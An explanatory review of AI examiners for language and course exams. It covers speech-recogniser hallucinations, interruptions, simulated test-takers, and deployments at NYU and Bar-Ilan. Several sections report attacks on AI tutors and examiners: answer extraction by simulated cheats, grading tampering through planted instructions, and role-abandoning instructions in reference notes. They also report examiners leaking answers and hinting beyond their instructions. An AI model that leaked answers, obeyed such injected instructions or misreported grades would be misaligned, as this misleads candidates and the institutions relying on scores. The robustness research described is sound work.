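Students also seemed more fluent with the AI. Pauses took up 12% of their turns, compared with 15% when they talked to a classmate. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the AI's interruptions. The system treated 0.2 seconds of silence as a possible end of turn, and the researchers counted only silences of at least 0.3 seconds as pauses. If a student hesitated and the AI started to speak, the silence became a gap between turns and did not count as one of the student's pauses. An examiner that interrupts could make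 a hesitant speaker seem more fluent if software measures fluency by pauses within turns.

Students took 0.61 seconds to start speaking after the AI finished and 0.32 seconds after a classmate did, probably because the AI's turns were longer and contained more information. An automated scorer that treats slow responses as poor fluency would penalize students for a delay that the AI probably caused. The students also spoke with some classmates face to face and could see when a turn was ending, so the AI may not account for the whole difference. The British Council, which co-owns IELTS, has called for re-examining how tests define and measure fluency, since learners pause and take turns differently with AI.

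Engineers have begun to measure these faults. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recorded and synthetic speech samples for testing conversational software. In 353 of the samples, a speaker pauses before finishing, and the score is the share in which the software wrongly takes the turn. Software that never spoke would get a perfect score on those samples, so the benchmark also checks whether it replies when the speaker has finished. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), which describes a later version, reports that recent speech models responded quickly but had trouble managing interruptions over several turns. A test developer would need the same measurements on recordings of language learners, with separate results for each level of ability.

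### Misheard answers

A misheard answer can lower the candidate's mark and also misdirect the conversation. A human rater who listens to the audio can correct the mark, but the candidate has still lost the time spent on an odd question.

Over 10,000 students at Japanese universities took the InteLLA system's test at home, and the results decided which English class they joined. Raters checked 300 randomly chosen recordings and found three that they couldn't score because of technical problems, such as audio too quiet for the speech recogniser or long network delays. At that rate, about 100 students in 10,000 would have had an unusable test, but with only three cases in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290.

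Those failures are at least easy to spot, but a test in which the software misunderstood two answers would probably have counted as ratable and could still have produced the wrong score. Saeki and colleagues report agreement of 0.869 between software and raters in this sample, somewhat lower than in their laboratory experiment but still high. The software therefore usually agreed with raters about the speech it had elicited, but this figure doesn't measure how the students would have spoken if the conversation had gone better.

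Because speech recognisers handle some accents worse than others, the average error rate is a poor guide to how often a given candidate will be misheard. If a recogniser got a crucial word wrong in 8% of answers from the tenth of candidates who share one accent, and in 1% of answers from everyone else, the overall rate would be only 1.7%. But in an exam of eight answers, about half the candidates with that accent would face at least one such error, compared with 8% of the others.

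The experiments with learners are poorly suited to finding such a gap, because each drew on a narrow range of first languages. The students in the role-play experiment all attended universities in Japan, and about half of the learners of German had Dutch as their only first language.

The model's reply can also miss the point even when the speech recogniser gets every word right. The model may respond to a minor detail or assume something the candidate never said. In a pilot of the spot-the-difference game, the researchers showed the AI the picture, but it hallucinated so much that they gave it written descriptions they had checked by hand instead. In this game, an AI partner that describes something not in its picture can make a candidate's correct answer look wrong.

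The effect on the score then depends partly on the candidate's temperament. One candidate goes along with the mistake out of politeness, drifts off topic and can lose marks, while another says, "No, I meant the other room", and can gain marks for repairing the misunderstanding. A test could include misunderstandings on purpose to measure this skill, as long as every candidate got a comparable one.

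### Recognisers that invent speech

A recogniser can also produce words when nobody has spoken. The best-known evidence comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who in 2024 ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence.

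Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the text it has already written. When the audio contains little usable information, it can produce fluent text that doesn't match what was said. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This is worrying for speaking tests because weaker speakers pause more. The 1% figure may not apply to these tests, though, since a learner searching for a word may not sound like a person with aphasia to a recogniser.

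An invented sentence can raise or lower a candidate's score. She may get credit for grammar she never used if the sentence is fluent and on topic. If it is off topic, she may lose marks for relevance, and a live AI interlocutor may ask her about it.

Most later work tests recognisers on audio without any speech, so any text they produce is invented. In a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such inputs. The same version did so for 86.88% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). The rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose, so neither figure predicts how often this would happen in an exam. But both show that a recogniser could invent words for a candidate who says nothing for ten seconds in a room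 with a noisy fan.

Newer speech recognisers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of files containing only noise, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, but they assembled the test files themselves and built the system mainly to recognise whispering.

Developers can reduce how often Whisper transcribes words nobody said. Aparin and colleagues adjusted its internal signals while it ran, which lowered its hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% but made it slightly less accurate on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of over 80% without that loss of accuracy. Before using either method, an exam provider should check whether any loss of accuracy falls mainly on quiet or hesitant speakers.

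A simpler remedy is to delete the phrases that a speech recogniser most often hallucinates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of them for this purpose. But many of the phrases Whisper hallucinates are repeated acknowledgements, which people also say in conversation. Removing them from a speaking test could delete some of the evidence that a candidate was listening.

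### An examiner that supplies the words

The over-helping that IELTS warns about can inflate a vocabulary score. Suppose a candidate says, "I was worried about, how do you say, the last day for giving the work". A friendly AI might reply, "Ah, the deadline! Do deadlines usually stress you?" She then uses "deadline" in her next answer, and a vocabulary scorer counts a word she didn't know until the AI said it. She also gets no further chance to explain her way around the missing word, which is a useful skill.

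The haunted-house experiment measured how much learners borrow from their partners. The researchers counted grammatical patterns, such as a noun with the correct form of "the", that a student used for the first time soon after her partner had used them. When they included only patterns from the partner's last three turns, students borrowed an average of 6.3 from the AI and 2.9 from a classmate. The AI talked more, which gave students more to borrow, but a difference remained when the researchers compared equal amounts of input (5.2 and 3.2).

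This result is promising for practice because learners may benefit from hearing good German and reusing it. In an exam, though, such borrowing means that a mark partly reflects what the examiner happened to say. Any effect on accuracy was small, with students getting about 82% of the patterns right with the AI and 80% with a classmate. Borrowing might matter more for a vocabulary score, where a single rare word can make an impression.

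A scorer with the full transcript could discount words that the examiner used first, but this would be unfair to a candidate who already knew them. To check for this, the researchers had each student describe a picture alone before the conversation, and didn't count words from that description as borrowed. A speaking test that begins with a monologue could do the same, although it would miss words that the candidate knew but didn't use in the monologue.

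### Human examiners vary too

Human examiners also interrupt, and some help candidates more than others. TOEFL Resources points out that IELTS holds about four million speaking tests a year, each with a single examiner, and that candidates often travel to centres where they expect higher scores. IELTS disputes that travelling raises scores, and the fact that candidates travel shows only that they believe it does. Still, so many examiners are unlikely to all behave alike.

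An AI partner may vary less than a human one. In *Human versus Computer Partner in the Paired Oral Discussion Test* (Ockey and Chukharev-Hudilainen, 2020), 40 people completed a discussion task with a human and with a computer, and four trained raters scored them. According to Saeki and colleagues, the study concluded that the computer might be better for a standardized test because it behaved more systematically. In the InteLLA role-plays, too, ratings of conversations with the AI followed the Rasch model's predictions more closely than ratings of conversations with tutors. The tutors may have introduced random differences between students, or they may have drawn out differences in conversational skill that a more uniform partner missed.

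An experiment at a Turkish university suggests that human and chatbot examiners can distort scores differently. In *Reducing anxiety and enhancing performance* (2026), 48 first-year students took one speaking exam with a chatbot and another with their instructors, two weeks apart. Average scores didn't differ significantly, but more anxious students tended to score lower with the instructors (a correlation of −0.50), while anxiety and scores were almost unrelated with the chatbot (−0.04). If anxious students had simply been worse at English, they should have scored lower in both exams.

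Students who were more comfortable with digital technology scored higher with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.35). In a group of 48, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.58. The more comfortable students may also have had better English, so the correlation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the difference. If it did, the exam had reduced one source of construct-irrelevant variance and added another. More practice might reduce the new one, since the students had never used a chatbot for language learning and got only a short demonstration and ten minutes of practice.

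### Volunteers and real candidates

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers whose results had no consequences. Volunteers tend to wait when the machine is slow and rephrase when it misunderstands, which keeps conversations going that might fail with a nervous candidate. A candidate whose visa depends on the result may also pause more than she would in a research session, and so be interrupted more often.

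Real candidates would prepare for the exam, but volunteers who use the system once have no reason to. Once people knew that silence prompts the AI examiner to speak, tutors could teach candidates to fill every pause with "let me think about that". The British Council worries about such AI-specific test-taking skills, which could raise scores without improving candidates' English.

The InteLLA placement test is a partial exception, because its results decided which class students joined. But a student who wants an easy class may prefer a low score, and few people would pay a tutor for ways to beat such a test. The sample was also small for finding rare problems. If one candidate in a thousand used a trick, a check of 300 recordings would have a 26% chance of including at least one case.

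## Tests of exam systems with simulated test-takers

A simulated test-taker is a language model instructed to play a candidate with a given level of knowledge or a given tactic. Simulated test-takers are useful because volunteers rarely try to cheat, and people who know exactly half of a syllabus are hard to recruit. A developer can also rerun the simulation after every change to the exam. But the results depend on how accurately the model imitates the candidate, and models are poor at imitating people who know little.

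### An interviewer without the answers

Challen and Zilles used simulated students to test their typed exam, in which a hidden evaluator guides the interviewer. In some parts of the exam, students explain an idea; in others, they defend an opinion or reflect on what they have learned. Only the evaluator has the rubric and reference answers. The interviewer gets only the evaluator's guidance, the text that students see, the title and general goal of the current part, the conversation so far, and instructions to prefer open questions and never give answers.

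Suppose a student says that in the Turing test a computer tries to pass as human. The evaluator marks the purpose as covered but not the set-up, and prompts the interviewer to ask how the test is organised. The evaluator moves the exam to the next part once she has met every criterion or more questions seem unlikely to help her, so that one weak topic doesn't take up the whole exam. The ratings are then combined into one of four grades: Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory.

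Challen and Zilles split the work partly because a single model that has to chat and track a rubric tends to do neither well, and partly to stop students from coaxing out the answers.

But the interviewer ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose training data covered the Turing test. On a topic this well known, only its instructions stop it from explaining the answer. The split should protect best when the answers aren't public, as with the facts of an unpublished case study.

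### Keeping a simulated novice ignorant

A language model playing a student who knows nothing about the Turing test may still use what it learned about the topic in training. If this simulated student gets a good grade, the reason may be that prior knowledge, an interviewer that leaked the answer, or an evaluator that graded too generously.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a largely theoretical paper, calls this the "competence paradox" and recommends specifying exactly what a simulated student knows. But a written specification may not be enough. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers practise with. Each child had a written profile of what it knew and which mistakes it should make. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which people had already found at least one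 departure from the profile. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 67% of the departures consisted of knowledge or methods that the child should not have had. Because every conversation contained a departure, these figures don't show how often departures happen.

Xu and colleagues then recreated some of these moments. When GPT-5.3-chat played a child who subtracts incorrectly, it broke its profile again in 62% of trials if it was given only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% if it was also given the earlier conversation. A developer who tests a simulated novice with single questions may therefore overestimate how ignorant it will stay during an exam. More capable models generally kept to their profiles better, but extra reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

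Challen and Zilles solved the problem by inventing a topic. They described the "Korvath Procedure" as a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, and gave it a fictional inventor, a fictional 2011 paper and made-up measurements. Because the topic was not in any model's training data, each simulated student could draw only on the details in its instructions. The exam otherwise used the same software, rubric structure and grading rules as the real ones.

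The invented topic also means that the interviewer has no prior information about the subject, unlike in a real exam. The test can't show whether GPT-5.2 would give away information it already has about a real subject. Developers could check for this separately by trying to extract answers from the interviewer on real topics. The simulated student's knowledge would matter less there, because developers would examine only the interviewer's words.

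### What 619 passed checks can show

GPT-4o played all eleven simulated students because the safety filters on the exam's own model rejected some of the adversarial roles. Of the five honest students, four had knowledge matching the four grades, and the fifth knew everything but revealed it gradually when the interviewer asked for more.

The other six knew nothing and were adversarial. One tried to extract the answers, one presented made-up claims as fact, one said as little as possible, and one kept changing the subject. Another tried to tamper with the grading through planted instructions, and the last used psychological pressure. All eleven students received the intended grade, which for the adversarial six was Unsatisfactory.

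Software also checked every turn. It checked whether the interviewer's questions contained phrases from the reference material, whether the interviewer gave away the answer when asked, and whether the evaluator moved on too early or credited a point without evidence. None of the 619 checks failed.

Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it behaved as intended, so the clean result partly reflects when they stopped revising. The result would be stronger evidence if the final version had also passed tests with new simulated students not used in the revisions.

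Even a fresh test with no failures leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that zero failures can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the six adversarial students, the limit is about 39%. An exam on which 39% of such attacks succeed would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of withstanding all six. For 619 independent checks, the limit would be about 0.5%.

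But the checks were not independent. They came from eleven conversations, averaging 56 checks each, and an interviewer that behaves well in one turn will probably behave well in the next. A standard correction divides the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of checks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 619 checks are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 3%. If all the checks in a conversation passed or failed together, there would be only eleven independent trials and the limit would be 24%.

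The formula also assumes that the checks catch every failure. A search for listed phrases can miss a hint in different words.

The simulated students were more useful for detecting whether a change had broken something. After the first real assignment, Challen and Zilles noticed that the evaluator was ending conversations before good students could earn the top grade. They told it to keep asking questions until the student had met every criterion or stopped improving. When they reran the simulations, some of the weaker simulated students got the wrong grades, and the researchers fixed this before real students used the new version. Eleven conversations are enough to detect a large fault, but they provide little information about rare failures.

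### Real students and a second grader

The eleven real students were taking a course on AI literacy in spring 2026. They could repeat three assignments as often as they liked, and at the end of the semester they tried the system as a supervised exam on locked-down computers. They made 41 attempts, none of which counted towards a course grade. An attempt typically cost about 27 cents in model fees.

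The live evaluator gave 20 Excellents, 10 Satisfactories, 5 Needs Improvements and 5 Unsatisfactories. A technical failure left one attempt ungraded. Nobody reviewed the transcripts during the semester, so Challen and Zilles audited them afterwards. They had Claude Fable 5, a model from a different company, grade each complete transcript without seeing the live grade. Its grade matched the live grade in only 35% of the 40 cases and was within one level in 80%. It gave 2 Excellents, compared with the live evaluator's 20.

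The grades matched on 14 of the 40 attempts (35%). At least 18 of the 26 disagreements must have been on attempts that the live evaluator had rated Excellent. Among the 20 attempts with lower live grades, at least 12 matched.

To check whether Claude was simply a harsher grader, Challen and Zilles also had the conversations regraded by GPT-5.2, the model behind the live evaluator. GPT-5.2 also matched the live grades only about a third of the time, but it matched Claude's grades in 65% of cases and was within one level of them in all but one case. The way of grading therefore mattered more than the model. The live evaluator had built up its grade turn by turn, while both later graders read the finished conversation.

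This doesn't prove that the later grades were right. The two researchers graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six, while the two AI graders agreed on seven of the same ten. Ten transcripts is a tiny sample, and the researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases. One transcript got an Excellent from one researcher and a Needs Improvement from the other, partly because they disagreed about whether to average the parts of the exam or go by the weakest. An exam board would need to settle such rules before it could say whether an AI had applied them correctly.

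### Credit for the examiner's words

The audit suggested that the live evaluator was giving full credit for points students made only after pointed questions. None of the original eleven simulated students tested this, so Challen and Zilles added the "prompted knower", the student from the first section who knows everything but gives one fact per question. The rubric gives only partial credit for prompted points, so this student should get at most a Satisfactory, but the live system gave it an Excellent.

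The cause was reference terms that leaked into the evaluator's guidance. The earlier change telling the evaluator to keep asking may have made such leaks more likely, but the researchers don't report testing this.

Suppose the reference answer says that participants in a Turing test communicate only by text, and the student hasn't mentioned this. The evaluator tells the interviewer to ask whether communication is text-only, and the student replies, "Yes, only text." An evaluator checking for this point may then mark it as fully met, although someone who reads the whole transcript with the rubric in mind can see that the interviewer said it first.

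A student who is shy, or who has learned to answer only the question asked, can get an inflated grade without trying to attack the system.

A second reading helps because its grader has no conversation to steer and no earlier ratings to build on. The grader can check whether the student or the interviewer raised each point first. When Challen and Zilles regraded the prompted knower this way, it got a Needs Improvement. That may be too harsh for a student who knew everything, since the rubric would have allowed a Satisfactory. The second reading adds only one model call to a typical twenty.

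They suggest that an instructor should review attempts on which the two readings disagree. At the rate found in the audit, the instructor would review 26 of the 40 attempts, which would undo much of the saving in examiners' time. Reviewing only attempts on which the readings differ by two or more levels would reduce this to eight. Fixing the live evaluator's guidance would still be better, because a second reading can be used to withhold credit for a leaked term but can't show whether the student would have produced it herself.

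### Simulated cheats who do the work themselves

A simulated cheater can also be too weak to reveal a flaw. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested AI tutors that had the solution to a maths problem and instructions not to reveal it. Other models played students who tried to get the answer out of the tutor.

Three general-purpose models acting as tutors gave away the answer in 4% to 14% of conversations with simulated students that had been told, but not trained, to cheat. In 61% to 75% of conversations, the students gave the answer themselves, often after following the tutor's hints. When a model trained specifically to cheat played the student, the same tutors gave away the answer in 34% to 82% of conversations. The rate for the tutor that had looked safest rose from 4% to 70%.

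Challen and Zilles also relied on models that had been told to cheat but not trained to. Their invented topic stops a simulated cheat from solving the problem itself, but it doesn't make the cheat persistent or skilful. However, their interviewer, unlike the tutors, doesn't have the answer. A trained attacker would be a much harder test of their system, particularly if it tried to extract reference terms through the evaluator.

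Zhao and colleagues also tried having a second model check each of the tutor's replies and a third rewrite any that contained the answer. Against the simulated student trained to cheat, this cut leakage from 70% to 4% for one tutor and from 34% to 6% for another, but only from 82% to 61% for the third. These tutors were fairly small models, and GPT-5 withheld answers much more reliably, although its hints sometimes revealed too much. In a spoken exam, checking and rewriting replies would also lengthen the pause before each one.

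### When the examiner leaves its role

An examiner can also fail without leaking anything. *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turns conventional adaptive tests into conversations. It uses item response theory to pick a question from a bank, and a language model rewords the question as natural dialogue. The model then interprets the test-taker's reply as one of the answers the scoring system recognises. If the reply is irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, the model writes and asks a similar question.

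A system that combines a question bank with open generation has the problems of both. A reworded question may be easier or harder than the original, but the scoring system still uses the original's difficulty. The software may also ask again when a candidate's earlier answers make a correct answer look like a lucky guess. A nervous candidate who starts badly and then gets a hard question right may therefore have to answer again, while someone who started well doesn't.

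Yu and colleagues report that their system estimated ability as accurately as conventional methods with about 20% fewer questions. Fifty volunteers who took a personality test both conventionally and as a conversation preferred the conversation. However, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate test-takers when calibrating the questions, and a model that answers too many questions correctly could make them look too easy. An equal error on every question would only shift the scale, but if the model did better on some topics than others, candidates who got questions on its best topics would receive too little credit for correct answers.

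The researchers also examined 50 failed interactions. Hallucinations, in either the model's replies or its summaries of answers, accounted for 34%. In 28% the model spoke as someone other than the examiner, and in 26% it added redundant talk. The remaining 12% were correct predictions that the model-based check had counted as wrong.

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the system failed. Hallucinations would affect 3.4% of conversations if one in ten failed, but only 0.034% if one in a thousand did. The shares are also imprecise, because 34% of 50 is 17 cases, and the true share could plausibly be from 21% to 49%. Still, over half of the sampled failures involved a lost role or redundant talk, which a check for false statements could miss.

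*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put models in the role of a teacher and measured whether they would help with requests a teacher should refuse. It tested 14 models on 801 such requests. The attack success rate, the share of requests a model substantially helped with, ranged from 27.0% for Claude 3.7 to 81.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Larger models weren't always safer. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3, the rate was 60.4% for the smallest model, 75.2% for the middle-sized one and 70.0% for the largest.

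These rates would be alarming in an exam, but in this test the instructions that set up the teacher's character already contained a mistaken belief that justified helping. In an exam, the provider writes those instructions, and developers train models to rank them above anything a candidate says. The results are therefore more relevant to a badly designed examiner, such as one instructed that its main duty is to help every candidate succeed.

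Only 125 of the 801 requests concerned academic misconduct, and each test consisted of a single exchange. It is unclear whether misconduct requests succeeded more often than others, because the paper's main text reports a significant difference between topics but a figure caption reports none. DeepSeek-V3 judged all the responses, including its own, although its judgements agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 200.

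### An examiner that is safe but unusable

No attack would have succeeded against a model that refused every request in that test, but such a model would be useless as an examiner. Harada (2026) measured both safety and usefulness in *Balancing Safety and Educational Availability in a Large Language Model-Based Virtual Patient*. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played patients in five fictional cases, and the software asked it the same ten questions in each conversation. Medical schools use similar role-plays, with actors as patients, to examine students.

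Harada scored how well the patient's answers conveyed the facts of the case, using a measure called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the reported facts that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the case's facts that the patient reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score was 0.901 in normal conversations. It did not fall when the student's questions included an instruction to abandon the patient's role (0.927), but it dropped to 0.489 when the model received a similar instruction as a reference note. The checks found no forbidden disclosures, contradictions or harmful statements in any of these conversations.

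A test only for unsafe output would therefore have passed a patient that was no longer useful. Refusals rose to only 4.7%, so most of the loss must have come from answers that lacked the relevant facts. In an exam, a student could ask all the right questions but learn very little, and so look like a poor interviewer.

Candidates can't normally edit an examiner's reference notes. But some exams ask about the candidate's own essay or project, and the software may give the model that document as reference material. The model might also follow an instruction accidentally left in a case file from an earlier draft.

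A simple filter that removed instruction-like text brought the score back to 0.903. Harada describes the filter as a proof of concept, and it targeted the kinds of wording used in the test, so it might miss others. The model also received all ten questions at once, so errors could not build up from turn to turn. The 100 conversations in each condition repeated the same five cases, which makes them less informative than 100 different cases would be.

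### What motivated people would do differently

Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people who did 165 tasks with an AI agent to 31 models that played users in the same tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, offered more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. If an AI examiner misheard "fifteen hours" as "fifty", a simulated test-taker might go along with it, and the developer would not see the argument a real test-taker might start.

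Simulations also represent some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user changed the tested system's measured success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An exam provider that tests with only one such model could mistake an effect of that model for a property of the exam.

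Teachers also find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language, according to research summarised in *StudentSim* (2026). Such students are unlikely to panic, lose their train of thought or give a rambling, partly correct answer. Typed simulations bypass speech recognition and turn-taking, which caused many of the problems in the experiments with language learners.

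Simulated cheats probably differ most from real candidates in motivation. A simulated cheat follows a tactic that a developer thought of, and it gains nothing by succeeding. A candidate who needs a visa can combine tactics, drop those that fail and pay for advice. If each new idea for manipulating an examiner had a 1% chance of working, six simulated cheats with one idea each would have about a 6% chance of finding a weakness, while 500 candidates with different ideas would have a 99% chance. Other candidates could then copy whatever worked.

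Real exams don't automatically close this gap, because successful cheating may go unnoticed. Ipeirotis and Rizakos examined 73 real students in New York, but nobody had asked the students to look for weaknesses. Before launch, a provider could pay people to try to raise their scores by manipulating the examiner, with a bonus for each method that works. These testers would have a reason to keep looking, but less time than tutors who prepare candidates for the same exam year after year.

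## AI examiners in real courses and job interviews

AI examiners have questioned students for real grades at New York University and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In the Philippines, a recruitment firm has used one to interview tens of thousands of job applicants. These students and applicants had something to gain from doing well, unlike most of the volunteers and all of the simulated students in the earlier studies.

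### The New York exam

Ipeirotis and Rizakos ran their exam in a course on managing AI products. Students had been handing in thoughtful project reports, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. The oral exam was meant to show who understood the work. It lasted an average of 22 minutes for the 36 students who took it in December 2025 and 30 minutes for the 37 who took it in spring 2026. Students took it at home, at any time within a nine-day window.

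Three AI agents divided up the conversation. One checked the student's identity, one asked about her project, and one discussed a business case from the course, such as the property company Zillow's failed home-buying programme. Each agent received the student's details but not the earlier conversation, so a muddled discussion of the project couldn't affect the discussion of the case.

The examiner's instructions were to ask one question per turn, repeat a question word for word on request, and wait through ten seconds of silence before asking whether the student was still there. The examiner broke all three rules. It broke the last one because the voice platform had its own five-second timer, which the instructions couldn't change.

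Grading the December exams cost $10.30 in model fees, and the voice subscription cost $99 a month. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750. Their comparison leaves out the subscription, the time spent building the system and the time staff spent supervising it.

### Which repairs worked

In the spring exams, a new program checked each of the model's turns for multiple questions and made the model try again if it found them. The share of question turns with more than one question fell from 31% in December to 11%. But the spring exams had more turns, so the average student still faced about three such turns, down from about five. Turns with three or more questions almost disappeared.

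Rewording was harder to stop because the only remedy they tried, a firmer instruction, reduced it without eliminating it. Software could instead store the last question and replay it, so that the model could not reword it.

The examiner's voice was easier to fix. In December it used a clone of a professor's voice made from a conference speech. Students called the voice aggressive and condescending, and one asked the developers to "make it less mean". Replacing it with a calm stock voice ended the complaints.

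The examiner gave students clues when they stumbled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perfect homework, blank stares*. Nobody fixed this feature, and it may have affected grades. Under its published instructions, for example, the examiner should suggest that a lost student treat the problem as an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and ask what the control would be. Yet designing such experiments was one of the five skills the exam graded. The graders' instructions don't specify how much credit to give after a hint like this, so a student who needed the hint could get the same mark as one who thought of the experiment herself.

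### Why software should pick the case

In its first week, the New York examiner kept choosing the Zillow case, the last of the eight on the published list. It had been instructed to vary its selection and not to default to the first or last item. If all eight cases had been equally likely, the chance of any one case coming up in six of seven exams would have been about one in 5,000. After Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed Zillow, the examiner chose a case on predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams over the next two days. An even draw would have produced about three.

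A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then using those probabilities to pick one. Asking it to choose at random doesn't make the probabilities equal, since they still depend on its training and on the wording and order of the list. It also can't vary its choices from one student to the next, because each exam is a new session with no record of its earlier choices.

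Ordinary software can easily draw cases at random. In spring, a program drew the case and gave it to the examiner. All eight cases came up, and the most common appeared in 8 of 37 exams, well within what chance would produce. The program can also log each draw, so the university can show a student that nobody steered her towards a hard case. Some cases may still be harder than others, but students can't predict which one they will get, and no group will systematically get the hard ones.

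### Agreement among three graders

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 graded each transcript on five criteria worth up to four points each. Each model graded separately, then read the others' scores and evidence and could revise its own scores. Claude then combined everything into a final grade. In the first round in December, Gemini averaged 16.3 points out of 20 and Claude 13.0, so a student's grade would have depended heavily on which model marked her.

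After the exchange, all three models gave the same score on 74% of the criteria, up from 29%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also report Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. α rose from 0.52 to 0.86, so the remaining disagreement was 14% of the level expected by chance. In spring, α rose from 0.65 to 0.90.

These figures are less reassuring because the graders were no longer independent. Models that read each other's scores can converge on a wrong one, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule this out, though they point out that the models cited passages from the transcript when they changed a score. All three models also graded from the same transcript, so a transcription error would affect all three scores. A person reviews an exam if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point, or if Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint.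 Only one of the 37 spring exams met either condition, and the rule can't catch an error that all three models make.

The graders also had instructions to allow for the examiner's faults. When the examiner asked several questions at once, the graders were to mark only the ones the student had answered. They were to accept an answer to any version of a reworded question and to ignore hesitation. These rules stop a student from losing marks for a question she didn't get to, but she can't get credit for what she would have said.

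The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 December exams themselves. The instructor's marks were close to Gemini's generous ones, but he accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading the evidence for them. The check was informal, and reading that evidence may have led him to accept deductions he would not have made alone. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they haven't had experts regrade exams without seeing the AI's marks, or checked whether scores are equally accurate for different groups of students. They also didn't measure how well the system transcribed accented speech.

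### How students felt about it

Students filled in a voluntary survey after the exam but before they got their grades. Thirty responded in December and 32 in spring.

| Share of respondents who | December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| had enough time to think | 40% | 56% |
| considered the examiner a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| felt comfortable speaking to an AI | 23% | 44% |
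| thought it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

The repairs probably explain some of the improvement, but the students were different and several things changed at once. Even in spring, most respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one. Unfamiliarity with oral exams doesn't seem to be the main reason, because all nine respondents who had taken one before also found the AI exam more stressful. About half of each group would have preferred a written exam, while the share who preferred an AI oral exam rose from 13% to 25%.

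Students' experiences differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than a typical exam, while an international student struggled to put thoughts into English under time pressure. In spring, more students complained that it was unfair for everyone to get different questions, which is unavoidable in an adaptive exam.

### Exams on students' own work

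Bar-Ilan has run a larger exam of this kind, in which students had to explain programs they had submitted in an operating systems course. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports that 247 students sat it a total of 546 times, in Hebrew or English, and that the results counted towards their grades. The students could use AI to write the programs, but then had to answer three typed questions about them in 16 minutes, in a recorded room with no invigilator. The clock stopped while the AI composed its next question.

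Staff reviewed a list of topics in advance and removed those they considered unfair or answerable from the assignment sheet alone. The AI then wrote its questions from the remaining topics and from specific lines of the student's program. This is a compromise between open generation and selection from reviewed questions, because staff checked the topics but not the questions themselves.

A second model rated the quality of the program without seeing the conversation, and a third graded the conversation without direct access to the program. The exam counted for 75% of the final grade and the program's quality for 25%. Exam scores correlated with students' average degree grades (0.42) but hardly at all with the quality of their programs (−0.07). The near-zero correlation makes sense if AI can write a good program for a student who doesn't understand it. However, the correlation with degree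 grades could partly reflect general skills such as writing clearly under time pressure. Sarne and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the scores match those of human examiners. They report that students were sceptical at first but rated the exam more favourably after taking it twice.

Students are less eager when an AI exam is optional. Sarne and colleagues cite a trial that offered Socratic Mind, another AI examiner, to 579 students as an extra-credit assignment, and 147 of them never tried it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos note that Socratic Mind's developers also saw it ask several questions at once, which suggests that the fault comes from language models rather than from one voice platform.

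*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a simulated viva, the oral exam in which students defend a thesis, built to check whether a student wrote an essay. It has not been used in the classroom. The model is given the essay, generates four or five questions, and then rates from 0 to 100 its confidence that the student wrote it. In the only published demonstration, Drake answered questions about an essay he had written as an undergraduate, and the model gave him 95. No score was published for someone who had not written the essay, so the demonstration does not show whether the model can distinguish authors from impostors.

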